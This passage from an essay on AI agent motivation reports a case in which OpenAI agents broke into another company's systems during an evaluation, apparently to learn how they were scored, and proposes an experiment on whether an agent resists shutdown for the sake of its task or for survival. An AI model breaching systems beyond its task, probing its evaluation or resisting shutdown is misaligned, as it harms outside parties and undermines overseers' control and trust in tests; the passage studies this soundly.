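Foresight also lets an agent investigate how it is being tested, which the falling towers in the evolution experiments could not do. During one evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the evaluation was scored. If that reading is correct, the agents went far beyond their task without any apparent wish to survive, and the case fits the experiments on misleading scores better than those on survival.

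Researchers could test whether an agent protects itself as a means or as an end by changing *s*, much as psychologists feed a rat before letting it press the lever. They would give the agent good evidence that a replacement will finish its job, then tell it to shut down. If the agent resisted before but now complies, it was probably protecting the job. If it believes the evidence and still resists, survival matters to it for some other reason.
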